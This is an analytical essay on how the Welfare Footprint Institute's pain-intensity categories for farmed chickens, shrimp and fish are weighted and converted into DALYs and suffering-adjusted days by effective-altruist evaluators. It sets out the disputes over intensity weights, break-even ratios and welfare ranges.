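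The Institute's only numerical suggestion comes from Wallenstein and colleagues (1980), who studied pain after surgery and pain from cancer. They numbered levels of pain from 1 to 8, with "excruciating" at the top, and fitted power laws to patients' distress:

**distress ≈ 0.99 × level^2.99 (after surgery)**

**distress ≈ 1.1 × level^2.14 (cancer)**

At level 8 these give 496 and 94. The Institute doubts that the patients' worst pain was Excruciating by its own, much stricter definition. It suggests that if the pain was Disabling, an hour of Disabling pain might be 94 to 496 times as bad as an hour of Annoying pain.

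Vasco Grilo pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that level 1 in the original study was "none", so this range compares severe pain with no pain at all. Grilo thought "weak" pain, level 3, a better match for Annoying, which brings the ratio down to between 8 and 19. The same formulas give the results for other starting points:

| Level matched to Annoying | Ratio to level 8, cancer | Ratio to level 8, after surgery |
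|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 86 | 501 |
| Just noticeable (2) | 19 | 63 |
| Weak (3) | 8 | 19 |
| Mild (4) | 4 | 8 |

The first row differs slightly from 94 and 496 because the Institute took the height of each curve at level 8 without dividing it by the height at level 1. The choice of word matters far more than this difference. Grilo's reading seems better, since an animal in Annoying pain does feel something unpleasant, but the data don't show whether that feeling is "just noticeable", "weak" or "mild".

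Another reader objected that the numbers 1 to 8 were arbitrary labels for words. The step from "severe" to "excruciating" may be much bigger than the step from "just noticeable" to "weak", in which case the steep curve comes partly from the numbering. This undermines the Institute's claim that unpleasantness grows faster than intensity, but it matters less for the ratio between two named levels, provided patients can put meaningful numbers on their distress. Schuck-Paim largely agreed. She replied that such scales only rank levels of pain, that she knew of no good or recent studies, and that this was why the Institute kept the intensities separate.

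None of this evidence covers Excruciating pain, whose weight affects the total most. Some laboratory evidence suggests that the full range of pain could be enormous. People who touched surfaces at 43 to 51 °C judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) asked people to compare their worst experience with their second worst, and the average ratio was over 100,000. A few very large answers may account for much of that average, and people remember extreme pain unreliably.

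Schuck-Paim has suggested a better survey, which would train people from different backgrounds on the definitions and then ask how much they would pay to replace an hour of Disabling pain with an hour of Hurtful pain. She added that the Institute lacked the staff and time to do it alone.

### Severity against duration

Rethink Priorities asked whether brief agony or long-lasting milder pain does more harm to farmed animals. For a 2022 report, William McAuliffe and Adam Shriver spent four weeks looking for experiments that made people or animals endure one or the other, but found none.

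They did find reasons to distrust intuition in both directions. People tend to remember the worst moment and the end of a painful procedure, and may prefer a longer version with more total pain if the extra part is milder. That makes duration seem less important than it was. Very long periods are also harder to imagine than a moment of agony. Jonker and Norman (2022) found that most people in a choice experiment on health behaved as if they added severity and duration together, and only a minority as if they multiplied them. Multiplying a weight by a number of hours would therefore misdescribe the majority's preferences.

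McAuliffe and Shriver then brought together animal welfare scientists, pain researchers and philosophers, including Schuck-Paim and Alonso, in April 2023. Rethink Priorities' *“Dimensions of Pain” workshop* describes the experiments they considered. In one design, an animal learns that one place brings brief, severe pain and another brings longer, milder pain, and researchers observe which place it avoids. This probably exaggerates the importance of severity, because animals may have evolved to avoid severe pain at almost any cost. In another design, the animal works to escape each pain, and researchers use its effort to measure how bad the pain is. This probably exaggerates the importance of duration, because no animal can work 100,000 times harder to avoid one pain than another. Ethics boards also would not approve experiments that cause pain as bad as the worst on farms, and no known biological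 marker tracks how bad pain is over a lifetime.

The participants disagreed about what to do without such evidence. One thought that severe harms already received too much attention because they are striking. Another argued that severe harms are easier to fix, since farmers can see the pain of surgical castration, for example, but not the slow effects of castrating cattle with a tight band. McAuliffe and Shriver favored prioritizing the longer harm when it is at least moderately severe and lasts thousands of times as long. They estimated a probability of about 20% that the most severe harms cause at least as much suffering as the longest-lasting ones, and suggested devoting roughly that share of resources to the most severe harms.

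Their best argument is that agony should be compared with the harms farmed animals endure for long periods, and even the "mild" ones are often fairly severe. Agony might well be thousands of times worse than an itch, but to outweigh months of lameness it would have to be thousands of times worse than lameness.

### Break-even ratios

Someone who hasn't assigned weights to different intensities of pain can still work out which weight would change a decision. The Welfare Footprint Institute gives the example of one system that causes 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain and another that causes 5 hours of Disabling pain. The two are equally bad if an hour of Disabling pain is 200 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain. If it is less than 200 times as bad, the first system is worse.

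The Welfare Footprint Institute has applied the same method to chickens. These are some of its estimates, in seconds per bird:

| Harm | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective electrical stunning, average broiler | 62 | 70 | 1 |
| Stunning set to limit carcass damage, average broiler | 68 | 156 | 70 |
| Lameness, average fast-growing broiler | 805,464 | 193,068 | 0 |
| Chronic hunger, broiler breeder | 15,014,160 | 7,056,000 | 0 |

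Slaughterhouses that set the current low to protect the meat often fail to knock the bird out properly, which leaves it with 70 seconds of Excruciating pain on average. Lameness causes 193,068 seconds of Disabling pain. Leaving Hurtful pain aside, the two harms are equally bad if a second of Excruciating pain is about 2,800 times as bad as a second of Disabling pain (193,068 ÷ 70). The Institute mistakenly quotes the seconds for the lamest birds, but its ratio of roughly 3,000 fits the average bird. It also gives a ratio of over 14,000, which counts a second of Hurtful pain as equal to a second of Disabling pain. If Hurtful pain is a tenth as bad as Disabling pain, the ratio is about 3,900.

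No reform removes all lameness, so campaigners need to compare what the reforms achieve. Slower-growing breeds prevent about 33 hours of Disabling pain and 25 seconds of Excruciating pain per bird. Replacing poor stunning with effective stunning prevents 86 seconds of Disabling pain and 69 seconds of Excruciating pain. Again ignoring Hurtful pain, the two reforms are equal if Excruciating pain is about 2,700 times as bad as Disabling pain. This figure varies from 1,100 to 4,300 across the range for Disabling pain. At a weight of 1,000, the highest in the Institute's ten-minute example, the change of breed would prevent more weighted pain.

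The ratio for hunger in breeding birds is much higher, about 100,000, but a comparison per bird is misleading because each breeder has many offspring, all of which go to slaughter. If each breeder had 100 offspring, the ratio would fall to about 1,000.

The Institute adds that its figures leave out the later effects of chronic harms, such as infections in lame birds, and that including these effects would raise the ratios further. Slaughter has no later effects on the bird, but the same reasoning would not justify dismissing mutilations early in life as brief, because their effects continue afterward.

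A break-even ratio of 2,700 means that people who would put stunning first have to believe Excruciating pain is more than 2,700 times as bad as Disabling pain. Neither the ratio nor the human studies establish whether that is true.

### Whether agony can be outweighed at all

Some philosophers reject the calculation because they hold that mild pain can never be as bad as extreme suffering, no matter how long it lasts or how many individuals feel it. The Institute's 2022 book on broilers came close to this view, treating the relief of extreme pain as more urgent "regardless of how long" milder pain lasts. That is hard to reconcile with its break-even calculations, which assume that enough lameness can outweigh a bad death.

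Grilo (2026), in *All pains are comparable?*, argues against any such barrier. If someone holds a hand in hot water, raising the temperature by an extremely small amount cannot make the pain incomparably worse. A series of such steps leads from lukewarm to boiling, so the pains at the two ends must be comparable too. Grilo extends the argument to every state of every organism and accepts the consequence that slightly warming cold soil for enough nematodes (tiny worms) would be better than preventing a trillion human-years of extreme torture.

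A commenter took that conclusion as a sign that the argument was wrong, and replied that gradual causes can have abrupt effects. For example, a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and a loop of string is either knotted or not. If pain depends on something like this, a tiny physical change might push it across a real boundary. Grilo answered that a sudden jump is still a jump between comparable quantities, as when water boils and its density drops. This seems right, since even a thousandfold jump leaves a finite ratio. However, Grilo concedes that the argument needs every step to be certain. If each step had a 99% chance of holding, a chain of 1,000 would have about a 0.004% chance. Someone could also accept that all intensities are comparable but deny that mild pains spread over many individuals add up without limit.

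The opposite view, that no amount of milder pain can outweigh extreme pain, also has an awkward result. In the comments on the forum post *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, one reader argued that some pains differ in kind from others. Another asked whether this meant accepting ten years of Annoying pain to avoid a 1 in 10^100 chance of a tenth of a second of Excruciating pain. It does if extreme pain takes absolute priority however unlikely it is.

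Much of this dispute may not matter for farmed animals. Rethink Priorities gives moderate credence to the idea that no amount of very mild pain can outweigh a severe pain, but considers many chronic harms on farms too severe for this idea to apply. Even if Grilo is right, the argument shows only that some weight exists, not whether it is 10 or 10,000.

Saulius Šimčikas, who had used the Institute's figures to assess chicken campaigns, objected on more practical grounds: donors and retailers want to hear that a reform cuts suffering by roughly half, and a list in which Annoying pain rises while the other intensities fall may leave them unsure whether the reform helps. Without official weights, Šimčikas had made some up, less carefully than the Institute would have, and later thought they had been used in a serious cost-effectiveness estimate.

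Schuck-Paim replied that the Institute needed estimates it could defend in full to academics and to the industry, and that people would give any weights too much prominence. She offered to review weights that someone else proposed. Leaving out weights matters little when one option causes less pain at every intensity, or when the only increase is in Annoying pain, because any plausible weights would then give the same ranking. But funders who compare chickens with shrimp, or slaughter with housing, need weights, so Šimčikas has the better argument in those cases.

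### Sums without weights

Schuck-Paim has explained that the Institute now sometimes adds hours across categories without weighting them. It reports Disabling and Excruciating pain together as "intense pain", and every category except Annoying as "moderate to intense pain". She justifies this by saying that the boundaries between categories are uncertain, and that analysts who cannot tell whether a minute was Disabling or Excruciating can still be confident that it was one of the two.

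Adding up hours of pain at different intensities to report total time in pain does not imply that they are equally bad, just as counting the days above 30 °C does not imply that they were all equally hot. But using the total to rank reforms, or dividing it by a cost, gives every hour equal weight. A slaughter method that turned every Excruciating minute into a Hurtful one would then score no improvement. Schuck-Paim told Šimčikas that the Institute had described aviaries as cutting a hen's time in pain by about 60%. Most of that reduction is in the mildest category of pain. By the Institute's estimates, Annoying pain accounts for 64% of the hours saved and Disabling pain for less than 4%.

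These totals are also easily misunderstood. The trout study described its ten-minute total as "moderate to intense pain". The Independent's headline changed this to "excruciating pain", although the article quoted the study's phrase correctly further down and elsewhere shortened it to "intense pain". The journalist was careless, but the study's label made the mistake easier to make. The Institute avoids the word "moderate" for single intensities but uses it for the sum.

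### Suffering concentrated in a few animals

Even when the four intensities are reported separately, an average does not show how pain is distributed among animals. Effective stunning causes an average of one second of Excruciating pain per broiler, while a bird still conscious when it enters the scalding tank has 116 seconds. The average would be one second whether every bird felt one second or one bird in 116 was scalded alive and the rest felt no Excruciating pain. Weighting the intensities cannot distinguish these cases, because the same weight applies to both.

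Many people would find the second case worse, either because they give priority to the worst-off or because they think the hundredth second of agony is worse than the first. The Welfare Footprint Institute says it is unclear how far milder suffering in many animals can offset extreme suffering in a few. Its full table for chickens gives the worst possible outcome for stunning and lameness next to the average, but not how many birds suffer that outcome. Its headline figures for cage-free housing and slower-growing breeds give only the average.

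## How Rethink Priorities and other effective altruists use the estimates

Someone choosing between helping hens, helping shrimp and funding malaria nets has to rank these options, so users of the Institute's estimates add the intensity weights that it does not provide. Hours of pain also cannot be compared with a child's life saved without a common unit, so many users then convert the result into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit from global health. One DALY is the loss of a year of human life in full health, through early death or an equivalent amount of illness.

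Fischer (2024) explains that effective altruists need such a conversion to compare help for humans with help for animals, but objects that the DALY measures health rather than welfare. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' work gave the example of pain relief, which can transform the last months of someone with terminal cancer but barely change the DALYs.

### The chicken model

Laura Duffy, then at Rethink Priorities, first used the hen estimates to assess four American ballot initiatives on farm animals. Duffy weighted the hours of pain and converted them into equivalent years of Disabling pain. Rethink Priorities estimated that the initiatives averted about 0.10 such years per dollar and that hens accounted for about 99% of the benefit. Because the Institute's data covered only hens, Duffy assumed that confined calves and sows suffer for the same share of their lives as caged hens.

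Duffy's later model, used in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), converts pain directly into DALYs. To choose the weights, she compared the Institute's definitions with conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study, which gives each illness a disability weight. The table applies roughly the model's average weights to the move from a conventional cage to an aviary.

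| Intensity | Hours averted per hen | DALYs per year of pain | Average used | DALYs averted per hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 4,645 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Hurtful | 2,313 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Disabling | 275 | 2–10 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Total | | | | 0.24 |

Excruciating pain, at 60 to 150 DALYs per year, hardly differs between the two systems.

A forum user called titotal set out to reproduce the model's results in 2024, and began with this calculation:

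**(250 × 10 + 2,000 × 0.25) ÷ 8,760 = 0.34 DALYs per hen per year**

The 250 and 2,000 are rounded hours of Disabling and Hurtful pain averted, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The arithmetic is right, but the weights of 10 and 0.25 are the highest in Duffy's ranges, so 0.34 is a high estimate. The label is also imprecise, because these are hen DALYs that have not yet been converted to human ones, and they cover a laying phase of 40 to 60 weeks.

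Rethink Priorities replied that its own figure of 0.23, which looked comparable, was the benefit per dollar per year. Since each dollar reached about 2.18 hens, the model's benefit per hen per year was only about 0.1. The online version also mislabelled a result per $1,000 as "per dollar".

The figure per hen is low because of the laying periods the model used. It spread a caged hen's pain over 1.62 years and an aviary hen's over 1.19. The caged period is longer because farmers more often moult caged hens to keep them laying. But the Institute's estimates of hours in pain cover about one year in either system. Dividing them by the longer periods reduces the caged hen's 0.38 DALYs to 0.23 a year and the aviary hen's 0.14 to 0.12, which halves the difference. Rethink Priorities agreed that using the Institute's period throughout was sensible. It described its own choice of periods as in some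 sense more conservative, but could not say whether that choice had been deliberate.

The next step is to estimate how many hens a dollar reaches. Nearly everyone takes this figure from a 2019 report by Saulius Šimčikas. Campaigners spent about $57 million on cage-free campaigns from 2005 to 2018 and won pledges covering a flock of 310 million hens. If companies keep 64% of those pledges and the effect lasts 15 years, a dollar buys about 52 hen-years outside a cage. Šimčikas himself estimated 54 hen-years, or about 42 hens. Duffy cut the figure by 20–60% because the companies easiest to persuade had already agreed, though she had no source for the size of the cut.

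In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (titotal, 2024), the corrected calculation runs as follows:

- 42 hens per dollar, less 40%, is 25 hens.
- 25 hens at 0.24 DALYs each is about 6 hen DALYs per dollar.
- Multiplying by 0.332, Rethink Priorities' welfare range for chickens, gives about 2 human-equivalent DALYs per dollar, or 2,000 per $1,000.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, averts about 20 DALYs per $1,000, so by this estimate the campaigns are about 100 times as cost-effective. Earlier published comparisons ranged from 35 to 1,500 times, although all of them used the same hours of pain, the same welfare ranges and Šimčikas's report. titotal traced one estimate of 60 times to the laying period, and Vasco Grilo's estimate of 1,500 times mainly to heavier weights on pain. Grilo later cut the weight on Disabling pain to a tenth of its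 previous value, which alone lowered a revised estimate from about 1,600 times to about 460.

Other inputs also change the result. One commenter noted that Open Philanthropy expected future campaigns to reach a fifth as many hens per dollar as past ones, which would reduce titotal's figure of 100 to about 33. If chickens are weighted by neuron count, the campaigns are only about as cost-effective as bed nets.

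About 80% of the benefit in the model comes from reducing Disabling pain, and all of that reduction depends on the Institute's judgement that hens' frustration at having no nest can be Disabling. If the frustration is only Hurtful, the benefit per hen falls from 0.24 to about 0.03 DALYs, and the campaigns are about 14 times as cost-effective as bed nets instead of 100 times. The campaigns still come out ahead, but much smaller errors elsewhere in the model could reverse that result.

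The weights are hard to check. Disability weights run from 0 to 1, where 1 is as bad as death, so no illness in the Global Burden of Disease study could have a weight of 6 or 100, and Duffy had to extrapolate for the two worst intensities. Michael St. Jules argued in the comments that the weights for pain are probably too low if only feelings count. The people surveyed to set disability weights also value things other than feeling good, so they may rate a healthy year as worth more than the pleasure it contains. St. Jules would put a year of Hurtful pain at about one DALY or more, at least four times the top of Duffy's range.

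### Threats to farmed shrimp

Rethink Priorities also used the method to decide which problems on shrimp farms to tackle first. In *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* (2024), McKay and McAuliffe estimated the pain from 18 threats. They covered only the ongrowing stage, when shrimp grow to market size, because most research and farm surveys concern that stage. They included only penaeid shrimp, which make up 92% of farmed shrimp (*Methods for quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats*, 2024).

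The main change was to include uncertainty about intensity, which an ordinary Pain-Track leaves out. Rethink Priorities drew the percentages for the intensities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of percentages that always add up to 100. This lets an analyst record a best guess and, separately, their confidence in it. For example, parameters of 1, 8 and 1 for Annoying, Hurtful and Disabling pain give an average split of 10–80–10, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in the Hurtful share. Parameters of 10, 80 and 10 keep the same average but reduce that standard deviation to 4 points.

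McKay and McAuliffe found that chronic problems such as high stocking density probably cause the most suffering in total. McAuliffe has said that the model also includes uncertainty about the intensity weights, so the ranking does not depend on one chosen set, though extreme weights could still change it. Suppose crowding causes 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain and slaughter causes five minutes of Excruciating pain. Slaughter is then worse only if Excruciating pain is more than 12,000 times as bad as Hurtful pain.

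In Duffy's model, stunning shrimp before slaughter averts about 38 DALYs per $1,000, far fewer than cage-free campaigns do. Duffy attributed the gap to the nature of shrimp harvest and slaughter. Grilo, however, has estimated that a stunning programme run by the Shrimp Welfare Project is about 140 times as cost-effective as moving hens out of conventional cages. Grilo weights Excruciating pain at 10,000 times Disabling pain, while the middle of Duffy's ranges implies about 21 times. The two analyses also differ in other inputs.

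### Suffering-adjusted days

Ambitious Impact (AIM), an organisation that helps people start charities, uses its own unit, the suffering-adjusted day. AIM (2024) defines one suffering-adjusted day as being as bad as a day of Disabling pain for one human. AIM adjusts an animal's hours in pain for intensity, for the probability that the animal is sentient and for its welfare range. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, has used the same unit.

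For 2025, AIM combined two sets of weights. Six academic estimates received 45% of the influence. The other 55% went to answers from 77 people whom AIM or Šimčikas had surveyed, or who had posted their views on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo described most of these people as close to effective altruism and guessed that few, if any, had chronic pain. AIM used a weighted geometric mean:

**combined ratio = academic ratio^0.45 × survey ratio^0.55**

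In the academic set, an hour of Excruciating pain was only about 7 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain. Grilo put the difference between the two sets at a factor of 8,900. If that factor applies to this ratio, the survey answers imply a ratio of about 63,000, and the formula gives a compromise of about 1,050, which is far from what either set of evidence supports.

Grilo raised this in a comment on Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 recommendations, asking how anyone could be indifferent between seven hours of Hurtful pain and one hour of severe burning or torture. The evaluators replied that they had kept the weights to avoid large, possibly unwarranted changes from one year to the next. They had looked briefly at alternative weights, which tended to favour pigs and salmon over hens, but they thought these would not have changed that year's recommendations. They also considered the number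 of animals helped per dollar, because they did not fully trust suffering-adjusted days. Grilo objected that a simple headcount favours small animals, which may have less capacity for welfare.

AIM's update for 2026 set the ratio at 50, which makes 12 minutes of Excruciating pain as bad as 10 hours of Hurtful pain. Grilo thought practically everyone would choose the 10 hours. The researcher behind the update, who posts as weeatquince, expected people to be evenly split on average, with strong views on both sides, and cited the study of women in labour. Grilo offered a $10,000 bet that more than two-thirds of people would choose the 10 hours. weeatquince was willing to bet $100 and warned that the wording of the question could determine the result.

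| Source of the weights | Excruciating ÷ Hurtful | Hurtful pain as bad as 12 minutes of Excruciating |
|---|---|---|
| AIM 2025, academic set only | 7 | 1.4 hours |
| AIM 2026 | 50 | 10 hours |
| Rethink Priorities, middle of ranges | 600 | 5 days |
| Grilo | 100,000 | 2.3 years |

The Institute's definitions support Grilo's position. weeatquince matched Excruciating pain to 10 out of 10 on an ordinary pain scale, but the Institute reserves the category for extreme pain that individuals would not normally tolerate even for a few seconds. Someone who would willingly accept 12 minutes of a pain to avoid a bearable one is probably thinking of something milder than Excruciating pain. This is a reason to doubt the figure of 50, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

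The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees about the hours of pain. Slower-growing breeds spare a broiler many hours of Hurtful and Disabling pain, while effective stunning mainly spares it just over a minute of Excruciating pain. Under weights from the middle of Rethink Priorities' ranges, the change of breed is worth about 36 hours of Disabling pain and better stunning about 26 minutes. Under Grilo's weights, stunning is worth 192 hours and the change of breed 110. AIM's 2026 model now shows the four intensities alongside its single total, so users can see when a result depends on the weights.

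### Whether an hour means the same in a shrimp

The Institute anchors its pain intensities to human experience, so an hour of Excruciating pain would be as bad in a shrimp as in a human, if a shrimp can feel such pain. If the worst pain an animal can feel is no worse than Annoying pain in a human, analysts should ideally record it as Annoying.

But analysts infer intensity largely from how far pain disrupts an animal's behaviour. A shrimp that stops feeding and moving meets the description of Disabling pain, even if its worst possible experience would be mild for a human. When a reader pointed this out, Alonso agreed that there was a tension. He said behaviour was only a proxy and analysts also use neurological evidence, responses to drugs and evolutionary reasoning. These help rank one animal's pains by intensity, but they are much less useful for comparing a shrimp's scale with a human's.

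The Welfare Footprint Institute leaves that problem to an optional final step, which adjusts for differences in how intensely species can feel and in how they perceive time. Rethink Priorities and AIM instead multiply by a welfare range. Rethink Priorities estimates this range by combining evidence about traits that might indicate how strongly a species feels pleasure and pain. Its estimate for chickens is about a third of the human range, and a more recent one for shrimp is 8%. Grilo thinks one millionth, which is roughly the ratio of shrimp to human neurons, is also a reasonable best guess for shrimp.

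A multiplier reduces all of an animal's pain in proportion, while a ceiling removes only the intensities the animal cannot feel. Suppose an animal appears to spend 10 hours in Hurtful pain and 10 minutes in Excruciating pain. Suppose also that Hurtful pain is a tenth as bad as Disabling pain, and Excruciating pain is 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain.

| Adjustment | Total in hours of Disabling pain |
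|---|---|
| None | 168 |
| Welfare range of 0.1 | 16.8 |
| Nothing above Disabling | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.12 |

If the ceiling already accounts for the difference from humans, the last row discounts the animal twice. Multiplying hours by a welfare range makes the same error if the hours really are on a human scale.

When Grilo asked whether the published hours had already been adjusted, Alonso answered that they assume the animal is sentient and include no correction for species, so users must make any adjustment openly afterwards. Grilo had taken the phrase "absolute measures" to mean that hours in humans and shrimp were directly comparable. Alonso said that this equivalence was a temporary simplification, and that he personally found it very implausible that a shrimp could feel as intensely as a human. Multiplying today's estimates by a welfare range is therefore reasonable, but it would not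 be for any estimate that had already placed the animal's pain on the human scale.

Alonso suspects that the simplest sentient animals, such as earthworms, feel only weak pain and distinguish few levels of it. He expects a mouse to feel pain about as intensely as a primate, because he thinks their brains differ mainly in the parts that handle thought. In its argument about simple animals, the Institute distinguishes the range of pain intensities an animal can feel from its resolution, meaning how finely it can tell them apart. Both probably require energy and nerve tissue, and a weak signal may be enough to make a simple animal flee.

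A reader called Toby replied that stronger pain may go with more neural activity within one brain but not between species. An animal with few neurons might feel intense pain with little neural activity. Alonso accepted that the link was only a working hypothesis. The Institute suggests studying how finely animals grade their responses, but that would reveal more about how many levels of pain they can distinguish than about how intense their pain can get. For now, the Institute allows that a lobster boiled alive could be in Excruciating pain.

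### Who funds the Institute

Besides Coefficient Giving, the Institute's funders include Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave it a $50,000 grant for work on how farms handle fish before slaughter. Both funders also use evidence about animal suffering to decide where to give, and some of their money goes to campaigns that the Institute's estimates support.

This funding gives the Institute a reason to study problems that campaigners can act on, and perhaps to resolve doubtful cases in favour of reform. It is not evidence that anyone altered a result, and the Institute has published findings that are awkward for campaigners, such as that hens spend slightly less time in Excruciating pain in furnished cages than in aviaries. But agreement between the Institute and its funders should not count as independent confirmation. A better check would be to fund outside scientists to repeat the hen estimates,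 especially the one for nesting.
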